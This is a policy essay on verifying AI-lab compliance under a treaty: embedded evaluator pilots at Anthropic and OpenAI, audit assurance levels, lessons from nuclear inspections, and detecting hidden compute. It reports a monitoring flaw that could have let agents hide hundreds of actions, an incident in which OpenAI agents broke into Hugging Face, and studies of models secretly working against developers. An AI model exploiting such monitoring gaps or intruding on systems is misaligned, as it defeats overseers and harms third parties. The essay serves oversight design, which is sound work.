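The closest example in AI is the work of embedded evaluators, who have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Their safety reviews examine whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work. The reviews are voluntary rather than required by a licence or treaty, and the companies negotiate the terms of each one. Still, the disputes over access are much like those an inspectorate would have with a licensee.

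*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such review. In March 2026, one researcher from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being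 monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

The two organisations had a harder time investigating how OpenAI's agents broke in July into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that the organisations could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. Reuters reported that the work grew to six days over three visits, and that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

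A resident inspector could have asked for the missing transcripts on the first day and followed up on the second. Both 2026 reviews at OpenAI also support letting inspectors explore freely, because nobody writing a list of yes-or-no questions would have anticipated the monitoring flaws or the gaps in the transcripts.

### From September's pledge to November's agreements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator, but had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report.

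OpenAI published its own conditions that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that they covered four areas of work and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before evaluators made those problems public.

In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less than they had pledged. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened, at least towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with had control over their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over the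 full text.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators, and from press reports.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
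| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a longer review intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

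Apollo set out its four questions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026): whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

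None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. At a licensed facility, messages sent before anyone expected an inspection would be valuable evidence. If a researcher had told a colleague that R-1 was finished and the chips were free for "the other job", inspectors would learn more from that message than from a month of electricity readings.

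Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the restrictions. Transluce's staff will study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will see the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version of the report and can also hear complaints from Transluce.

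That restriction on publication would leave the public uninformed about the models that matter most at a licensed facility, since the facility might never release any of its models. For enforcement, however, inspectors would depend less on publication than Transluce does. They could publish a summary without the dangerous details and send the complete report to the inspectorate, whose members would decide what to do.

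### The case for and against the terms

The companies mainly worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, which is a reasonable concern because evaluation organisations often work with several AI companies. Reuters reported that the parties had discussed having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues agree that on-site evaluators may see more sensitive information than remote ones. They suggest background checks, separate workspaces, limits on what leaves the building, and waiting periods before evaluators change jobs.

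OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by WXPR, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that evaluators would see some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and saved copies of models.

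Transluce calls its pilot a first step but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo considers it essential that its agreement lets it say publicly what it could not examine. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually received for the Hugging Face investigation and stood by their findings.

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the reviews and the choice of evaluators, but pointed out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. This criticism matters most for licensing, because an inspector's main job is to check whether a laboratory follows its stated rules. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say on much of what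 evaluators examined, and that each evaluator had different terms.

The argument became more bitter in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedded assessment. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

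The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee could break a reasonable security rule while helping an evaluator, and a company could use such a rule to punish someone for helping. Either way, Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. A licensee's staff would have the same fear unless the law specified exactly what they could show an inspector.

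### Who pays the evaluator and who edits the report

Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. The two firms already have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, which also called for evaluators to control their findings.

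Refusing payment from AI companies removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator's independence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides workspace. METR also takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported its disclosure that needing access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Some of METR's staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Such ties are difficult to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations.

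Reuters reported that METR and Redwood edited the tone, clarity, emphasis and structure of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

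Companies also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, says that at least 20 are often necessary.

Arrangements for editing reports differed even between reviews at the same company. In the July monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can now say when redactions affect their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, from which companies could remove sensitive information but not findings they merely disliked.

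### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such reviews by how much an outside audit can rule out, including deception by the company. The dates and costs in the table are their January 2026 estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Cost and readiness |
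|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment and undeclared training | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; training log samples, computing records and staff interviews | Undeclared training and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and any part of the company | Sabotaged monitoring equipment or several parties colluding | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
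| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at AAL-1 largely take the company's word for what they cannot see. At AAL-2, they collect more of their own evidence but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they have the authority to examine any area of concern, and someone other than the company pays them. Even then, very suspicious outsiders would not rely on the result if the stakes were extremely high.

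Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for arms-control-style agreements between countries such as the United States and China. At this level, auditors would have to detect fairly small hidden training runs even if a powerful organisation was trying to deceive them. An inspectorate would need AAL-4 at a licensed facility because the licensee's government might be helping it cheat.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible at present. It requires computing records that nobody can alter unnoticed, checks for tampered hardware, and software mathematically proven correct. Even protected computing environments that let evaluators test a model without exposing either side's secrets had worked only on small systems not in commercial use. An AAL-4 audit would also need several independent teams and probably government backing to access national security information. The 2027 dates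 assume significant investment begins soon.

The November pilots fall around the first two levels. Apollo's four months fit AAL-2, but the limits on staff contact are closer to AAL-1. A licensed facility could reach the higher levels sooner than a large AI company, because its owners could design a single building with 1,000 chips for inspection from the start. The cost would be several million dollars a year, similar to that of the ten resident inspectors.

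### Access rights for a licence

A licence should guarantee at least the following rights before the facility receives its first chip, when the licensee still needs the inspectorate's approval.

| Right | Failure it responds to |
|---|---|
| Inspectors stay for as long as the licence lasts | The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site |
| They can read complete logs and run the models themselves | The same investigators could not query the model and waited until their last visit for fuller transcripts |
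| They can speak privately to any employee | OpenAI approves Apollo's contacts in advance |
| They can search internal messages about licensed work | OpenAI's assessors cannot read its Slack, according to Von Arx |
| The inspectorate appoints them, and a rejected inspector stays until a replacement arrives | Iran removed a third of the IAEA's core group of experienced inspectors at once |
| They can report on every model and disclose every redaction | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, and METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions in their July review |
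| The treaty's budget pays them, and they do no other business with the licensee | Accenture is both Anthropic's evaluator and its commercial partner |
| The law protects employees who speak to them | Two dismissed OpenAI employees believe they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators |
| The licensee can examine their equipment, and governments cannot use it | American operatives reportedly hid listening devices in UNSCOM's camera system |

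Inspectors also need a rule for when a licensee refuses them access, since Transluce can ask for more access but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The licence could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention and require the licensee to explain its refusal and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. If the two sides did not agree on an alternative within 24 hours, the licensee would have to pause the experiment until they did.

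The right to search messages will probably meet the most resistance, because messages mix research with private life. A laboratory with 60 staff who each send 50 messages a day produces about 90,000 messages a month. If 30 of those messages mentioned a hidden training run, inspectors who read 300 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. A search tool inside the secured room could examine all 90,000 and show inspectors only the relevant ones, but staff who were hiding something would avoid the obvious words. An employee who knew about the run could tell the inspectors which words to search for.

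## Looking for work that was never declared

Even if inspectors could explain every chip-hour at the example facility, repeat all of R-1 and read every staff message, they would know only that the licensee had kept to its licence in that building, and nothing about a rented office across town. A government that wanted to break the treaty would have little reason to do so in the one laboratory where inspectors work every day. It might even keep that laboratory compliant to make the rest of its declaration more believable.

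A perfect record at the licensed site therefore says nothing about completeness. Nuclear and chemical inspectors learned this by missing entire weapons programmes.

### Programmes that inspectors missed

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq had access to four locations at the Tuwaitha research centre, which they visited every April and November. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former inspector explains that most of Tuwaitha's buildings were not inspected. Iraq could also use the inspected buildings for other work between visits. It pursued the rest of its bomb programme, from extracting uranium to designing the weapon, at sites the inspectors never saw.

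Annual inspections left Iraq's nuclear programme "virtually undetected" (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Governments had underestimated it too. Before the Gulf War, Iraq was estimated to be at least four or five years from producing enough material for a bomb (Hirsch, 2004).

The programme was exposed after Iraq's defeat, when the ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere at any time, speak to anyone and demand any document. Overhead images from other governments led them to an army barracks to look for enrichment equipment Iraq had moved there. Iraq obstructed the visit, but in July 1991 it finally declared its hidden enrichment work. The former inspector thinks the agency could have detected part of the programme earlier, because Iraq had tried to buy centrifuge parts all over the world. Iraq's other main enrichment method used electromagnets and relied almost entirely on Iraqi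 equipment, and hardly anyone abroad noticed it.

Before 2002, inspectors in Iran checked declared nuclear material at sites such as the research reactor in Tehran. They did not know that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz or that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at a Tehran workshop. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) credits Iranian whistleblowers with revealing the programme. An exiled opposition group announced it publicly in August 2002. Under the older rule on design information, Iran did not yet have to describe the Natanz plant, because the plant was more than 180 days from receiving uranium, but the workshop tests were a clear violation. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the workshop for months and renovated the building, but in August 2003 they still found traces of enriched uranium there.

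Syria hid a reactor from IAEA inspectors. They visited the country's small declared research reactor near Damascus but did not know about a building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert, until Israel bombed it in September 2007. The United States said in April 2008 that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found uranium particles, but Syria refused further visits, and the agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Foreign intelligence services had known about it before the inspectors did, and Israel bombed it instead of asking for an inspection.

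Syria's chemical weapons declaration also left out some of the programme's agents, research and production. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW inspectors had access to the declared sites, and in this case they found much of the evidence of omissions themselves. From 2014 an OPCW team compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and found traces of chemicals that Syria had not mentioned. Syria amended its declaration many times, but by late 2024 the team had closed only seven of the 26 issues it had raised. A few months after the Assad government fell that December, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in the programme.

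### South Africa opens its records

South Africa shows how much inspectors can establish when a government helps them. It signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to check that South Africa's declaration was complete. The country had already dismantled a secret nuclear weapons programme but, as the Belfer Center at Harvard notes, disclosed this only in March 1993.

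Inspectors could measure the highly enriched uranium in South Africa's store. To find out whether there had ever been more, they had to work out how much the country's pilot enrichment plant could have made. South Africa had kept 15 years of operating records, against its own rules. An inspector interviewed by PNNL described reconstructing those years with hand calculators. Forensic laboratories in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink to check that the records weren't recent forgeries.

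The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports 22 missions and more than 150 inspections in South Africa in under two years. South Africa let the IAEA team into every facility it asked to see, including some that were not on the government's list. The team found a discrepancy in the pilot enrichment plant's uranium account, but resolved most of it by going through the records of particular operating periods and shutdowns with officials. It concluded that the plant's output was consistent with South Africa's declaration. A discrepancy at a larger plant, designed to make low-enriched uranium, remained unresolved.

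Even this search could have left a false impression. In September 1992 the team reported finding no evidence that the lists of facilities and material were incomplete. Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had once built nuclear weapons. The team's statement was still accurate, because South Africa had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to the civilian authority just before the agreement took effect. One inspector recalled that the agency would have had to raise the matter anyway, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could need.

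Inspectors of AI laboratories could do a similar reconstruction when a treaty begins. By then, laboratories will already have trained models on unmonitored chips. Inspectors could estimate how much computing the laboratories had used from their job logs, electricity bills and research notes, then compare it with the computing needed for the models on the declared list. Well before the treaty took effect, governments would have to order laboratories to preserve those records.

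### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA missed Iraq's programme partly because, for 20 years, it mainly checked declared material at declared facilities. Its agreements already covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, and allowed special inspections at other sites. In the early 1990s its board confirmed that inspectors also had to check that states' declarations were complete, but special inspections were a clumsy way to do this, and North Korea refused one in 1993. The board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in May 1997.

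A state that accepts the Protocol must tell the agency about research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material, and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* explains that inspectors can visit the places where this work happens and take environmental samples beyond declared locations. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting.

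Newspapers sometimes call this "anytime, anywhere" access, which the former inspector in the PNNL series considers misleading. He thinks only a country under compulsion, as Iraq was after its defeat, would accept such terms.

If a state has both a full safeguards agreement and the Protocol, the IAEA can conclude that the state has not diverted its declared material and has no undeclared material or activities. Without the Protocol, the agency makes no statement about undeclared work. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA until 1997, acknowledged that no system could give absolute assurance that such work did not exist. But a search that finds nothing can still be good evidence. In early 2003 inspectors with wide powers found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and in fact it had not.

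The provision on research without nuclear material is the most useful for AI. A similar rule could require states to report AI research groups that own few or no chips, so that inspectors could visit them before they had enough hardware to appear in the chip accounts. States would also report their production of chips and the networking equipment that connects them.

Military sites would be a bigger problem. The *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that the American version of the Protocol contains a national security exclusion. If an AI treaty had the same exclusion, inspectors could not check the places where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. The MIRI draft does not exempt military computing centres, but it would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites.

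### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

A state cannot refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW gives 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. According to Scher, no member had requested one by 2026, 29 years after the Convention came into force.

Suspected use of chemical weapons has not always led to an inspection in the suspected country. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but Wasil found that no official OPCW investigation followed. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in England but did not request an inspection in Russia.

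The Convention's rules suggest why states hold back. The state that asks for an inspection has to name the site and present its evidence, which may expose an informant or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that it has cleared its name, and it may respond with a request of its own. The accused state also has up to five days to prepare, made up of the notice period and the 108 hours it can take to let the inspectors into the site after they arrive in the country. Managed access then allows it to cover some of what is there. Removing every trace of a chemical plant in five days would be difficult, but two people with a van could remove a server with eight AI chips in an hour.

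The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, allows a shorter delay than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then other states could watch it and search anyone who left. But the draft also makes inspections easier to block. A challenge inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it, whereas one under the MIRI draft would need the consensus of the draft's own council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself.

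The draft would also allow no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If intelligence had narrowed a search to 200 buildings and only one contained the hidden chips, inspecting 20 at random would give a 10% chance of finding them.

A treaty could require each country to admit inspectors to, for example, five undeclared sites a year, some of them chosen by lot. A visit would then not imply that anyone suspected a violation, and inspectors would get regular practice.

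### How much computing a discovery takes

AI research is easier to hide when it needs fewer chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a MIRI study, covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and added up the computing used for all the models trained in the paper's experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, where he could find it.

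He concluded that about half of them would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, or under a limit on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. By his figures, 18 of the 36 took less than 10^21 FLOP, and nine of those took a negligible amount. Most of the nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can test without training a whole model.

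At the speed given in the facility's monthly account, 10^21 FLOP is about 0.1% of what its 1,000 chips can do in a month. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside monitored sites, could do that much computation in less than two days. The table applies the same speed to some of Barnett's examples.

| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
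|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind most language models (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 1.7 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 27 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, for matching a model's size to its data (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| Multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs (2024) | 1.56 × 10^23 | 9 months |
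| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once (2024) | 3.85 × 10^23 | 23 months |

"About half" somewhat overstates how easy hidden research would be, judging by Barnett's data, because some innovations need few operations but many chips. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s, although the tests involved very little computing. Only 11 or 12 of the 36 innovations fall within both limits. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36, and 12 of the 13 without them took more than 10^21 FLOP.

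The innovations that used little computing are mostly older. All eight from 2024 took more than 10^21 FLOP. Excluding innovations that used negligible computing, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But this growth may only reflect researchers running larger experiments because they have more chips. Barnett points out that a shortage of chips would push them to use less computing.

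His method counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts, which could have used much more computing than the successes. It also leaves out companies that keep their methods secret and all reinforcement learning work. His figures are therefore a lower bound on the computing researchers used, but a careful team might need less.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Hidden research may be harder than this, mainly because an idea has to work in a large model. According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail at larger scale. He also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the size of the training run. A team with 16 chips could test 20 ideas at 10^21 FLOP each in about five weeks, but it might not know which of them would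 matter at larger scale.

DeepSeek-V3 partly supports this argument. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours reported for DeepSeek-V3 with the 30.8 million, on better chips, used for a version of Llama that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The paper attributes part of the model's performance to multi-head latent attention and to a design that uses only part of the model for each token. By Barnett's figures, the experiments behind DeepSeek's versions of these two methods took 1.6 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A hidden team with 16 chips would have needed about 16 months to run both sets of experiments.

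This would slow down a small group, but 100 chips could complete a test of 10^23 FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government could therefore test ideas at a useful scale without building anything inspectors would be likely to notice.

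### Whistleblowers and interviews

Undeclared work may be easier to detect through people than through chips. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to detect covert projects. He proposes secure, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for good information. His model is the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

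A scientist who reports a secret government project needs protection more than money. The MIRI draft would cancel any contract that stopped people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and require other states to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaty gives informants no such protection from their own governments. They leave out rewards because states might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country.

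The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on the project's size. If each member had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decided independently, a project of 200 people would have a 98% chance of being reported that year. A team of five would have a 10% chance. The real figures would be lower if the organisers chose people for their loyalty. Whistleblowing is therefore least likely to expose the small teams that need only a few chips.

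Interviews could reach people who would never come forward. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If each team of interviewers saw two people a day for 220 days a year, about a dozen teams could interview all the technical staff annually. Interviewing all the conference attendees would take about 160 teams. Interviewers could ask each person what they had worked on since the prohibition began and compare the answers with those of colleagues.

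The MIRI draft would also let inspectors monitor where former AI researchers work. If several experts on the same subject had an unexplained gap in their careers, that would be worth investigating. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Helping former AI researchers find work would give them less reason to join a secret project and give inspectors a friendlier reason to stay in touch.

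Scher's catalogue also includes lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Even if a test were fairly good, most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Suppose 20 of 10,000 researchers belonged to a secret project, and a test flagged 80% of those 20 and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 members of the project and 998 innocent people.

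### Intelligence and search warrants

An inspectorate cannot search a whole country blindly, as Blix told the IAEA's board in December 1991, and much of the information about where to look will come from governments. He argued that inspectors should examine intelligence tips critically, since a government may have its own reasons for passing them on, but that refusing them all would be a worse mistake.

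For AI, the most useful intelligence may be about money and people. Scher suggests looking for payments for chip rentals and for unusual hiring. Analysts could also read published research, as the IAEA already does for nuclear science. If a productive group suddenly stopped publishing, inspectors could ask why, though the reason might be innocent, such as a change of subject or bankruptcy. Satellites are less useful for finding small projects, because a server with eight H100s uses up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and isn't visible from above.

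A secret AI project has to get its chips from somewhere, much as Iraq had to buy parts for its centrifuges. The MIRI draft would require tracking new chips from the factory and making a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100 equivalent. That should make it harder to assemble a new cluster, but it would help less with chips that people had bought before the treaty and never reported.

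Once inspectors suspect a particular place, they need the right to search it. Scher proposes international warrants for buildings, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve them. This would stop a government from protecting its own project and would also stop foreign officials from searching wherever they liked. A search might find evidence even after someone had removed the chips, because researchers usually write down their ideas and results, for example in shared notebooks.

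### Methods that nobody declared inventing

A secret team might also reveal itself by using what it had learned. A team with only 16 chips would eventually want a larger computer, and nearly all of those would be monitored under a treaty. Scher proposes reviewing the training methods used in large runs, which could then expose the team.

Researchers at a licensed facility may be allowed to invent new methods, so inspectors would need to ask where each one came from. Suppose R-1's code contained an unfamiliar way of adjusting the weights that halved the computing the run needed. The licensee should be able to point to the small runs in which its staff developed the method, along with their failed attempts. If the method first appeared with its settings already well chosen, someone might have developed it elsewhere. South Africa's surplus of highly enriched uranium raised the same kind of question,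 because the country's declared activities did not explain it.

With about 250 small runs a month, a licensee's researchers could invent a history for the method by staging a series of experiments that seemed to lead to a result they already had. The inspectorate could make this harder by requiring them to register a short prediction before each series. Real research usually contains surprises, so a series without any would look suspicious. It would not be proof, because some good ideas come to researchers outside the lab and work the first time.

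This check also cannot detect a team that trains its final model on hidden chips. It would limit such a team to the hardware it could hide, but that hardware would become more useful as training methods improved.

### Licensed staff with a second project

The example facility's 60 employees would need closer attention than other researchers because they would know the current forbidden methods and which approaches had already failed. An employee could save a secret team months of work in one conversation, without carrying anything out of the building.

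Scher suggests borrowing methods from companies that check whether employees are secretly working a second job. Inspectors could compare entry records, network activity and working hours, and follow up if someone's pattern changed. Scher also considers monitoring software on work devices, and secured offices where people may not bring phones. These measures would protect secrets inside the facility but reveal little about what a researcher did at home.

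The licence could require staff to declare other jobs, consulting work, investments in AI companies, and any AI chips they own or rent. Residents could review these declarations at the yearly interview. The licence could also adopt Scher's idea of having five or more employees from different parts of an organisation regularly sign statements that they know of no forbidden research. This would make it harder for an employee to claim later that he had misunderstood the rules, though it would not stop a determined government.

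Employees who leave are a greater risk than those who stay, since they take their knowledge with them and no longer meet the inspectors every day. The licensee could pay them for a few years after they leave, on condition that they report any new job and attend interviews. If ten people left each year and the arrangement lasted three years, the inspectors would have about 30 former employees to keep track of.

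AI systems could make human staff less important to a secret project. If a model at the facility could do AI research, a stolen copy could do that work on hidden chips, reducing the need for human researchers who might report the project or seek asylum. Scher considers AI systems that do research much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. For such models, securing the weights would matter more than monitoring staff.

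### Objections from civil liberties

Many of these measures would affect people who had done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A government that already watches its scientists could call a dissident a suspected AI researcher and use an international treaty to justify searching her home.

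The research ban would restrict speech, since the MIRI draft forbids states to assist banned research by publishing or teaching it. US law sets a precedent by treating information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979, the government dropped a case against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. An AI ban would raise the question more often because more people work on the mathematics involved. Someone studying a general problem in statistics could accidentally discover a better way to train AI. The draft would give such people a secure way to report their results, but it does not specify whether they could continue their work.

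Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligent system. That may be a good reason for a country to sign the treaty, but it does not protect a researcher whom the police search by mistake.

Scher and colleagues also propose limits on officials, who would have narrowly defined powers under the control of several countries and would have to be open about how they used them. The 16-chip threshold would exempt almost all hobbyists. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable, and they defend the research ban partly as a way to avoid it, because ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if training methods kept improving.

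Scher, who would leave most reviews to software, thinks whistleblower channels pose little risk of abuse, so it makes sense to start with them. The inspectorate could then interview people who had worked on restricted research and check their employment. It would need specific evidence and a judge's approval to carry out a search. Every year, it should publish how many searches it carried out in each country and how many of them found anything.

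## From a discrepancy to a finding and a penalty

Most investigations at a licensed facility would begin with a discrepancy in routine records rather than a tip about a secret laboratory. Suppose the example facility's power meters show 50 servers training a model for 18 hours one Saturday, while the licensee's log lists all 50 as idle. The servers hold 400 chips, so the discrepancy is 7,200 chip-hours. That equals the unexplained remainder in the monthly account and is enough for a training run that the licensee has to register.

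Naci Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, points out that a failed check could mean that someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. A licensee that can dismiss every failure as a malfunction is less deterred from cheating, but if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, false accusations will destroy the treaty. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on a series of steps that give inspectors more and more access and end in a verdict of error or malice. Cankaya asks readers what the steps should be.

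### Six steps

The table shows one way to do it. The deadlines run from the alarm.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline | What moves the case to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Inspector on duty | 1 hour | A second instrument gives the same reading |
| Ask the licensee | Head of the resident team | 24 hours | No explanation, or one that the records contradict |
| Widen the sample | Head of the resident team | 4 days | The explanation fails a test, or similar cases turn up |
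| Inspect specially | Head of the inspectorate | 7 days | Evidence of forbidden work, or a refusal of access |
| Report to the member states | Head of the inspectorate | 14 days | A conclusion that the licensee broke its terms, or that nobody can tell |
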